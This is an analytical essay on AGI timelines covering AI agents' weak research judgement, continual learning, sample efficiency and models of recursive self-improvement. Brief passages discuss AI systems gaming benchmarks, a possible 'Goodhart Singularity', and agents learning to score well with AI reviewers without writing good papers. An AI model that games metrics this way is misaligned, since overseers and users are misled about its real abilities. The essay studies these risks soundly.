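### Research judgement

For forecasts of AGI, judgement in AI research matters more than laboratory technique. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement in AI agents, using a method they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent. One paper was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six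 days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering had gone well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

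The agents went wrong in deciding what to do next. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and they never started over when an approach failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both used less than half of their model budget.

Kirgis and colleagues had even given the agents an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over some fifteen rounds and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They had much of the criticism they needed in writing, but lacked a sense of which objections should have made them start over. That sense is close to what AI researchers call research taste. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people now see taste as the main thing holding back automated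 AI research.

The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. However, they published their reviews and logs, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. The failures may still be temporary. Earlier runs with the model's reasoning switched off produced much worse writing and literature reviews, so better reasoning helps. The study is good evidence of what agents could do alone in mid-2026, but little can be inferred from it about how long their weakness will last.

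### Whether AI research can be scored

Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research of this kind. If most of it is raising scores that a computer can calculate, AI could get good at it through practice, as it did in mathematics. AI could then invent better ways of learning, and the missing records from other professions would matter much less. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, the way it has already automated mathematics.

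Patel now argues for this too, three months after taking the sceptic's side against Greenblatt. In a November reply to critics, Patel makes three claims:

1. AI research has measures of success that are general and easy to check. The main one is a model's loss on held-out text, which it hasn't trained on. Others are how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.
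2. Better learning methods spread beyond the field that produced them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to work for text and images in general. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding.
3. Better training text has come mostly from improved filtering and from text that models generate. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in law or medicine.

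Patel was answering an objection from Cindy Wu, who had written on X that someone must define a metric before anyone can improve it. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is "converting fuzzy concepts to formalized objects you can climb without gaming". The worry about gaming is often called Goodhart's law, which holds that once people aim at a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they cared about.

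Held-out loss partly solves the problem of scoring, because it is precise and has guided pre-training for years. But it doesn't track particular abilities, so a researcher who cares about legal judgement needs another measure. How quickly a system learns unseen games is closer to a measure of general learning ability, but only while nobody trains for it. A company could build thousands of practice games and get a system that learns new games quickly but is no better at learning a new job.

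Patel's stronger reply is that a real advance shows up on many different measures at once, while gaming one test shouldn't raise scores on the others. This reply holds if the measures are independent of what companies train for. Nathan Lambert argues in *State of play of AI progress* that the popular benchmarks aren't, because AI companies treat them as training goals. Tom Reed calls the possible result a "Goodhart Singularity", in which an AI improving itself against benchmarks seems to approach superintelligence but gains few abilities that work outside the laboratory. Keeping the measures reliable would require continually inventing new ones, which is the work Wu says Patel has left out.

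*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, partly supports both sides. It ranks the signals that AI systems use to improve themselves by reliability. According to a Korean summary, *재귀적 자기 개선(RSI, Recursive Self-Improvement) 기법에 대한 서베이 연구 (2/2)* (2026), formal proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by the results of running code, trained AI judges, and a model's own assessment of whether it is right. The strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use the most reliable signals, though Chen and colleagues present this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. This favours Patel wherever AI research consists of running code and reading off a number. The survey also supports Wu's point, because it describes systems that keep improving within a mistaken framing of the problem, an error that doesn't show up in the metric they are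 tracking.

METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic also fits both views, because it covers "well-specified tasks", a phrase quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR also cautioned that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the key stages of training. AI can speed up AI research because enough of the work can be checked, but people still make important choices, and the estimate doesn't measure how much would be lost without them.

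One experiment would test whether AI reviewers can score research taste. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected nearly everything, but they saw only bad papers, so they may reject whatever they read. Researchers could give them a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers and compare their rankings with those of experts who know each subject well. If the rankings matched, a company could train agents to score well with the AI reviewers. It would then have to check whether the agents' papers also impressed the human experts, since the agents might learn to score well without writing good papers.

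## Continual learning, memory and sample efficiency

People pick up most of their tacit knowledge by doing a job, so an AI system that could learn at work wouldn't need anyone to write that knowledge down first. Whether AI can learn this way depends on the three abilities in the heading. Suppose a podcast company hires a video editor in January:

- Continual learning means gaining lasting skill from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. By June, the editor cuts interviews better than in January and can still use the editing software.
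- Memory means keeping particular facts. In June, the editor remembers that a guest in February asked the company to remove an answer about a lawsuit.
- Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice. The editor's boss had to say only once or twice that the openings were too slow.

An AI system could have continual learning, memory or sample efficiency without the other two. For example, a system that stored all of a podcast company's emails would remember a lawsuit mentioned in them, but it might keep making episodes with slow openings. Retraining it on a million corrected openings would improve its work, but no podcast company has that many, so the system would have to learn from far fewer examples.

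### Why new training erases old skills

A language model's skills are stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the others. In each training step, a program measures the model's error on some examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, without accounting for any other examples. Since one weight usually contributes to many skills, a change that helps with new material can ruin an old skill, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

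Catastrophic forgetting can occur even in a toy network with two weights. The network's output is the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight. Both weights start at 1, so it correctly turns the inputs (1, 1) into 2. It is then trained on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Only the first weight affects that answer, so training raises it to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The old inputs now give 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have fitted both examples, and training on both together would have found them.

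Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erases old knowledge, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that some evidence suggests it may be worse in larger language models. The standard remedy is to mix old data with the new, which gets expensive when the old data are most of the internet. People forget gradually, possibly because the brain's hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately, while the neocortex changes slowly.

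AI companies freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so using the model doesn't change them. If the weights kept updating, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning users could gradually undo its original training.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagrees that forgetting is so hard to fix. On a podcast described in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. But Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so his forecast is about his own company's approach and should carry less weight than a demonstration in a large language model would.

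### Patel's argument in 2025

The best-known argument that missing continual learning would delay AGI is in an essay that Patel published in June 2025 on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). It has four premises:

1. Employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Language models don't improve this way. A user can correct a model during a session, but the lesson is gone when the session ends.
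3. The substitutes are poor. Detailed instructions can't replace practice, summaries lose important details, and reinforcement learning needs a specially built practice environment for each part of a job.
4. Nobody has an obvious way of adding lasting learning to current models, so it probably won't arrive within a few years.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that month, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, even with more data on office tasks.

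Patel based the second premise on over a hundred hours of trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated their work five out of ten. If Patel rewrote a bad paragraph, the model's next suggestion was often good, but the model lost that improvement when the session ended. For the third premise, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, and concluded that no student would learn to play from the notes.

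Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, after six months on the job, an AI video editor would understand a channel's audience as well as a human editor would.

Patel expected very rapid change after that second milestone. Copies of one model could work in every occupation and pool what they learned, which might produce something like superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. Patel was therefore sceptical about the next few years and unusually bullish about the following decades.

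Sutskever agreed with Patel about continual learning in their interview later that year, according to Transformer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that users couldn't tell an AI agent something and expect it to remember. He listed this among several deficiencies that he said would take about a decade to fix.

Greenblatt replied to the 2025 essay that the third premise mistook a difference of degree for a difference of kind. Greenblatt thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems did this worse because they judged their own work poorly and learned too little from each attempt, but they were improving at both. Greenblatt also doubted the first premise. In mid-2025, AI agents couldn't match what a software engineer does in three hours,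 and a lack of on-the-job learning couldn't be the main reason for failing at such a short task.

Greenblatt has been right about software so far. The longest time horizons on METR's tasks rose from around an hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours in 2026 without continual learning. But these tasks are self-contained, so they don't test most of what an employee learns in six months. Patel could therefore still be right about the video editor.

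### Keeping six months in context

The simplest way to give an AI editor six months of experience is to keep all six months in its context window, the material a model can take into account at once. The model would then use in-context learning, adapting to that material without any change to its weights. This can be very sample-efficient. The one paragraph that Patel rewrote was enough to improve the next. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz paraphrases Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting in-context learning to fall somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning.

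Several models can take in one to two million tokens at once, and two million is about 25 novels. An editor who hears, reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would go through about 6 million in six months and 12.5 million in a year of 250 working days.

Storing that much context takes a lot of memory. For each token, a language model keeps two lists of numbers at every layer, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier material and take information from the values. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128, and 16-bit values (two bytes each), one token needs:

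2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

A working year of 12.5 million tokens then needs about 4.1 terabytes of memory. That would take 15 AI chips with 288 GB each to serve one employee. At $4 an hour per chip, the memory would cost $60 an hour, about as much as many professionals earn. In the simplest design, the chips must also read all 4.1 terabytes for each new token they produce.

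Compression changes this a great deal:

| How the year is stored | Size |
|---|---|
| All keys and values, 16 bits each | 4.1 TB |
| The same, 4 bits each | 1.0 TB |
| 4 bits each, and only one layer in four keeps the whole year | 0.26 TB |
| The text alone, at four bytes per token | 0.00005 TB (50 MB) |

The third version fits on a single chip, so storage alone doesn't rule out a year-long context. But its coarser numbers and fewer layers may lose important detail. Models also tend to do worse with very long inputs, and Amodei has suggested that this happens when companies train them on shorter inputs than users later supply. Patel quotes that remark in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) as a sign that skill at short tasks may not carry over to long ones.

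Patel's main objection there is that a store of this kind grows with every month and every user. People compress their experience into general lessons instead of keeping a complete record, and Patel thinks this compression helps them apply the lessons to new situations. On this view, an editor who could replay every meeting since January might still be worse than one who had forgotten most of them but learned what makes an opening work.

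### Written notes and retrieval

The 50 MB of plain text fits on an ordinary disk, and software can search it and put relevant passages into the context window. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, and researchers at Meta introduced it in 2020. An AI agent can also write notes for its future sessions. These are the main forms of memory in current products, and they suit facts like the guest's request about the lawsuit.

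Notes suit skills less well. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), graded models on ten broad abilities, including storing new long-term memories. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on that ability, though GPT-5's overall score was more than double GPT-4's. Hendrycks and colleagues regarded huge context windows and retrieval as ways of compensating for the missing ability. If they work, a manager may not care that the model lacks the ability itself. The zeros are from 2025 and don't measure how useful today's agents are with good notes.

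More recent descriptions of memory in products are still critical. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after the summer of 2026, describes this memory as large collections of text files that software inserts into an agent's context. The author complains that Claude often ends a response with something irrelevant from its memory, such as the user's job search in an answer about fruit flies.

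Notes can also leave out the reason for a decision. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would undo an improvement they had made together, because its summary of the session didn't explain why they had made it. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz suggests this is easily fixed by writing the reason in the code beside the improvement, as human programmers do. That should work for reasons someone can state, but it would help less with judgments that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of when a pause has gone on too long.

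*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the hope that notes and longer context can substitute for continual learning to aviation, where engineers succeeded without copying how birds flap their wings. The comparison supports that hope only if the substitutes do the same job. Notes work when a worker needs to look something up, but most occupations also require getting better with practice.

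### Putting the lessons into the weights

A company could instead collect records of what its AI agents did each week and train the model further on them. The *AI 2027* scenario includes such a routine, with updates that are weekly at first and later daily. Patel thinks companies waste an opportunity by not learning from deployment. He estimates that they use 30–50% of their computing power to answer users, and those sessions show what customers need and which mistakes the model makes in real workplaces.

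Retraining the whole model for one podcast company would be wasteful and would risk catastrophic forgetting. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Each set takes about as much storage as a short phone video, and Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. Transformer likens it to putting sticky notes on a cookbook, which works for changing a few recipes but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's podcasting problems in 2025, and that nobody had packaged it as an easy product. If he was right, the models fell short partly because that product didn't exist.

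Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it is in use. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger network whose weights stay fixed. The memory network's weights change most when it predicts the input badly, so in the example, the boss's first complaint about a slow opening would change them more than the tenth. Google's researchers reported that Titans could find facts in inputs of more than two million tokens. That is good evidence of better memory, but finding a fact in a long text is much easier than becoming a better editor.

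In November 2025, Google researchers followed it with Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to preserve older skills, somewhat like the hippocampus and neocortex. The published tests used small language models, and a method that prevents forgetting in a small model may not do so in a large one, which has far more knowledge to preserve.

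Some researchers at Anthropic expected continual learning to be solved quickly. In August 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By late November 2026, that prediction looked likely to fail for any system the public could use. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* attributes agents' continual learning entirely to text files and surrounding software, and Patel still can't use GPT-6 as a video editor. Companies may have better unreleased systems.

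Current models can learn from a single example within a session, but they don't keep the lesson when the session ends. Putting it into the weights usually takes many examples, because training is much less sample-efficient than human learning.

### How much data people and models need

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares how much language people and AI models learn from. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Companies train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much language as a person, and one trained on 100 trillion gets 500,000 times as much.

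People still learn from fewer examples than models do after basic education. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning often has a model try the same problem hundreds or thousands of times. Teaching a model each skill also takes the work of hundreds of paid experts. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and attributes most of the improvement in models to more and better data.

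There are several objections to the comparison:

- **Evolution.** People might start life with the benefit of hundreds of millions of years of learning. Patel replies that the genome holds about 3 GB, far too little to contain anything like the terabytes of weights in a frontier model. The true figure is lower still, since three billion DNA letters at two bits each come to about 0.75 GB. Evolution could still have provided good learning rules and a few useful expectations, which take little space. In one set of Atari-style games, a program with built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals learned nearly as quickly as people. This makes the human advantage less mysterious, but engineers would still have to find equivalents for office work.
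- **Other senses.** Including sight, sound and touch raises a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, by Patel's estimate. With 100 billion, the gap shrinks to between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Patel answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same point. This shows that no single sense is essential. It doesn't show that the rest of a child's experience adds nothing, because a deaf child still sees and a blind child still hears.
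- **Choosing what to learn.** Children can ask questions and explore, which in theory could save an enormous amount of data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* doubts that this explains much, because what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative.
- **Earlier experience.** Teenagers learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours, but only after years of seeing roads and moving around. In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the author describes this as fine-tuning after "a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". A critic in the discussion agrees that comparing those hours with all of Waymo's training data is unfair. Patel allows for about 16 years of experience and still finds that self-driving companies needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

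Bigger models do learn more from each token, so perhaps companies could close the gap by building a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. The 2022 scaling law known as Chinchilla puts a limit on this. Its formula for a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, E is a floor, and A and B are constants. When a company divides its compute optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is about 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the size of the data term. An infinitely large model would eliminate the parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without changing the loss. The company could then use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, and a commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2* makes the same estimate and compares it with a gap in sample efficiency of a thousandfold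 to a millionfold. The formula describes today's training methods, so it is good evidence that size alone won't match human sample efficiency, but it isn't evidence about what a new method could do.

### When poor sample efficiency matters

The strongest reason to discount the gap is economic. A model that has to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer is still a bargain, because a company can train it once and then run copies of it for billions of sessions. Nobody would hire a person who needed that much training. Patel accepts this argument for common tasks, which include much of what accountants, analysts and programmers do.

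It works less well when the lesson is useful to only one employer, or when attempts are slow and nobody can repeat them. Patel's example is using ordinary websites, where progress has been slower than in coding even though anyone can check whether an AI agent bought the right item. A company can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel expects AI-built copies of popular websites to solve that problem, but nobody can build a reliable copy of an election campaign or a new business.

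The podcast editor is in between. Companies can train a model on general editing, but feedback about a particular boss and audience amounts to a few comments a week. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagines a continual learner that needs 100 times as much practice as a person. The boss would have to demonstrate each task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten. Such a system could still be valuable where thousands of copies do the same work and share their corrections, as in customer support. But it would be hopeless at learning one employer's private habits unless context and notes compensated for its slow learning.

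The brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. In 2025 Greenblatt expected training runs to reach 10^27 operations soon, equal to about 3,300 lifetimes. If AI could learn as efficiently as a person from the same data, using similar computing power, one such run should produce something vastly superhuman. Greenblatt therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners. Human-level sample efficiency may then arrive after AGI, even though some forecasters treat it as a requirement.

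### Whether the gap has to delay AGI

Mowshowitz thinks a collection of workarounds could be enough. After years of education, an employee may still take years to become profitable. Few companies have put comparable effort into teaching an AI system one job, and they have had little reason to, because a better model would soon replace that system. If progress slowed, the investment would become worthwhile, and firms could combine examples, tools, notes and fine-tuning. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates than Patel's for when AI could do taxes and learn on the job. Nathan Lambert similarly expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

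This reply is convincing for jobs that a firm can reorganise around AI. It is weaker for definitions of AGI that cover nearly every occupation, because people would have to assemble the workarounds for each job. An AI system that could assemble its own workarounds would remove that objection, and it would also have much of the ability Patel says is missing.

Kokotajlo told Patel in 2025 that continual learning was their only serious disagreement, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 rather than 2032. His forecast doesn't depend on workarounds, because he expected AI to speed up AI research first, so that an advance that seemed likely in 2032 would arrive within months. He now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would bring the advance forward too. Tom Davidson of Forethought agrees that automated research would probably find a more sample-efficient method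 quickly, and points out that humans show one is possible. Reed disagrees, telling Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms.

Arguments for late AGI often end with the claim that it needs a new paradigm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, but denies that AGI must therefore be far away. The timing depends on how new the paradigm has to be. Alexander lists the landmarks that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. If continual learning needs a change about as large as step-by-step reasoning, it could come within a couple of years. If it means starting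 again from ideas as old as the multi-layer network, it could take much longer.

The shrinking intervals in this list are weak evidence that discoveries are speeding up, because the recent discoveries are also smaller. The list is better evidence that a missing ability can appear quickly. Reasoning models are the best precedent, though people disagree about how long they took to develop. Patel counts two years, from GPT-4 to o1, for an idea that looks simple in hindsight. Mowshowitz thinks those two years include the time spent coming up with the idea and committing to it, and that implementing it took about four months.

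More people are also looking for alternatives to scaling. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several leading researchers who have left frontier companies to do so. If scaling stopped improving models, the large companies could move many more people and chips to this work. None of this shows when continual learning will be solved, but anyone who expects it to take decades needs to explain why it is much harder than the problems researchers have solved since 2017.

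### What Patel changed in November 2026

Patel has now largely accepted Kokotajlo's argument. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

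Patel's view of what models lack has changed much less. Answering critics on 24 November, he said that missing learning abilities still make models less productive and that AI is worse than people at almost everything. Well-scoped coding is a small part of information technology, which he puts at about 1% of the economy. But he no longer thinks people have to solve continual learning before AI progress can accelerate. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the resulting systems to be general in the way people are.

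In 2025 Patel already thought that AI able to learn on the job would soon transform the world, and that view has changed little. He now thinks such AI is more likely to arrive this decade, because he has changed his mind about whether AI will soon automate research.

Patel's own earlier work gives a reason to question the new forecast. In June he doubted that training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years. If the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 came mostly from better data, automated researchers could repeat that much progress in a year without producing a system that learns like a person. To produce one, they would have to discover something that human researchers had missed.

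Video games could provide an early test of these abilities. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). A system that mastered an unfamiliar game in a few hours, and still played it well a month and fifty other games later, would have much of the ability to learn and remember that Patel's video editor has, unless it had trained on many similar games.

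## Whether automating AI research would shorten the remaining path

Patel and Kokotajlo both expect AI systems to take over AI research soon and then to find the abilities that they still lack. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. AI will take over most of the work of AI research.
2. The extra research effort will speed up progress even without extra chips.
3. Each improvement will make the AI researchers better by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one.
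4. The faster progress will extend to the abilities that AI still lacks for other jobs.

The most dramatic possible result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI keeps improving AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. AGI could also arrive early without an explosion. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the automated researchers' ability, the acceleration will fade, but it may last long enough to reach AGI.

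### A simple model of the loop

Let S be the level of a company's AI software, meaning how much it gets out of a given stock of chips. If S doubles, the company can train an equally able model with half the compute, or run twice as many copies of it. Let R be cumulative research input, all the research effort so far. The model relates them by:

S = R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research effort as the number of times S doubles for each doubling of R. With r = 1.2, doubling R multiplies S by about 2.3, and with r = 0.7 it multiplies S by about 1.6.

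While people do the research, R grows at a rate set by how many researchers the company employs. Once AI does it, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips. R then grows at a rate proportional to S:

dR/dt = k × S = k × R^r

Here k is a constant. Integrating from R to 2R gives the time that one doubling takes (for r other than 1):

T = R^(1−r) × (2^(1−r) − 1) / (k × (1 − r))

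The next doubling starts from 2R instead of R, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. There are three cases:

- If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so the formula reaches infinity on a particular date.
- If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.
- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing in percentage terms.

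Suppose the first doubling of R takes six months:

| r | Time for ten doublings of R | Time for the tenth alone | Software gain after ten | Time for a 1,024-fold software gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 35 months | 1.7 months | 4,096-fold | 32 months |
| 1 | 60 months | 6 months | 1,024-fold | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 182 months | 39 months | 128-fold | 480 months |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because software doubles only r times for each doubling of R. A 1,024-fold gain is about one and a half steps in the GPT series, if better software is as good as more compute. That gain takes under three years in the top row and 40 years in the bottom row.

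With r = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after 46 months. No real company could match that, because training runs take time and there must be some limit to how efficient software can get.

Even the case in the bottom row could bring AGI much closer. Suppose that R had been doubling every two years while people did the research, and that AI cut the next doubling to six months. With r = 0.7, the first five doublings would take 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2 and 13.8 months, or about four years instead of ten. No doubling before the eighth would take longer than two years. A forecaster who thought AGI was five doublings away should therefore bring the date forward by about six years, even though the loop is too weak to sustain itself. People often argue about whether there will be an intelligence explosion when they mean to argue about whether AGI is near, which is a separate question.

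### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research input. If efficiency doubled every 12 months while research input doubled every 14, r would be 1.17. If research input had really doubled every 11 months, r would be 0.92. So a modest mistake in counting researchers can move the estimate from above 1 to below it.

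In a 2025 analysis of how large a software intelligence explosion might be, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. That range hardly constrains a forecast. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 7 months at the top of the range and 61 years at the bottom. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for several kinds of software also fell on both sides of 1. Its estimate for the chess engine Stockfish, which has unusually good records, was slightly below 1.

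Software efficiency is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Patel and Han's experiments with small models imply a halving about every 18 months. For the same research input, this slower rate would make r less than half as large, though small models probably understate the gains at the frontier.

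The cause of the gains is also hard to identify, because over the past decade AI companies both hired more researchers and bought many more chips for them to experiment with. If the chips produced half of the improvement, crediting all of it to the researchers would make r about twice as high as it would be with a fixed stock of chips. Correcting for this would lower the centre of Forethought's range to 0.6.

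### When AI does only part of the work

The simple model assumes that doubling S doubles research effort. It may do less than that, so suppose research effort grows as S^e instead:

dR/dt = k × R^(r × e)

The loop now sustains itself only if r × e is at least 1. As long as people do some of the work, e is likely to be below 1, because better AI speeds up only the rest. Extra copies also have diminishing value, since some experiments can't start until others finish. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 Epoch AI report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that this limit on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI automates research. If doubling the copies raised useful effort by about 40%, e would be 0.5. With r = 1.2, the product would be 0.6, and the loop would slow down. Adding human researchers has diminishing value too,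 so estimates of r from past data already include some of this loss.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine many such links in one model, which represents AI progress as a network of causes. They multiply the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, so r and e are both elasticities. Using data from before mid-September 2026, they calculated that the loops were "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though the loops seemed to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and list the measurements AI companies would have to publish to improve it.

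A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If human research effort grows at a steady rate and AI multiplies it by S^e, then R eventually grows 1/(1 − r × e) times as fast as it would without AI. When r × e is 0.15, growth is 18% faster; at 0.5 it is twice as fast, and at 0.9 it is ten times as fast. Forecasters who agree that the loop is below the threshold can therefore still disagree widely about how soon AGI will arrive.

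### Whether experiments need too many chips

The main objection to this argument is that AI research also requires testing ideas, and tests use chips. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, those researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ. Let L be research labour and C the compute for experiments, both starting at 1 and equally important at the start:

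Output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The value of σ says how easily extra labour can replace missing compute. At zero it can't replace any. At exactly 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × C. Below 1, output has a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) however much labour the company adds:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times the output | 10 times | No ceiling |
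| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

If σ is 0.5, a company with a hundred times the research labour makes only twice as much progress, and nothing but more compute will raise that further. If σ is 0.8, progress can accelerate much more before compute limits it.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure σ in 2025 with data from leading AI companies. In one version of their model, σ was about 2.6, which would mean that labour easily replaces compute. In another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, it was roughly zero. The result depends almost entirely on what counts as an experiment.

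People who expect early AGI have two good replies. The first is that better software lets each experiment use less compute, so effective compute for research grows with S even when nobody buys more chips. This holds only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, without experiments at the frontier. The second is that AI researchers could waste less compute by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early and choosing better experiments, though that takes the research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing in mid-2026. Companies also keep buying chips, so any ceiling set by compute would rise every year.

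### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. All of them are self-reported, and the companies chose what to measure:

| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research work that Claude leads, under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
| Anthropic | Research work that Claude leads or collaborates on | Over 90% |
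| Anthropic | Research work that Claude completes autonomously | None |
| Anthropic | Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level, in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own productivity with the newest internal model | About 12 times, in October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Pace of model improvement, from the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times the earlier pace |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of under 15 minutes done without human help | 86%, in the first seven months of 2026 |

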